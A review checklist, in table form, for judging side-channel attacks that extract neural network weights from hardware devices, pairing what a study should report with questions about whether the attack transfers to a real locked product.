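| Every change to the device, including triggers, clock speed, cooling and disabled functions | Could the attacker make the same changes to a locked product? |
| Which hardware details the attack uses and where they came from | Are they public, or did the researchers design the circuit themselves? |
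| Whether profiling and attack used the same unit | Does the profile work on a second unit with a fresh setup? |
| Whether the attacker sees, chooses or zeroes the inputs | Can those exact numbers reach the first layer of the product? |
| Which outputs the attacker sees | Does the product reveal them? |
| The architecture, number format and batch size, and whether the weights are trained or random | Does the target resemble the network that the product runs? |
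| The equipment, its price, the sampling rate and the search for a probe position | Who could buy, borrow or rent it, and who could operate it? |
| The average and maximum number of traces, including discarded ones, and the total recording time | How long would this take at the product's normal speed? |
| How many weights the attack recovered in each layer, out of how many | Did the researchers supply correct earlier weights, and what happens without them? |
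| For a defence, each attack tried and the traces it needed with the defence on and off | Did any attack use everything that the threat model lets the attacker know? |
| Easier routes that the work leaves out of scope | Would a real attacker use one of them instead? |
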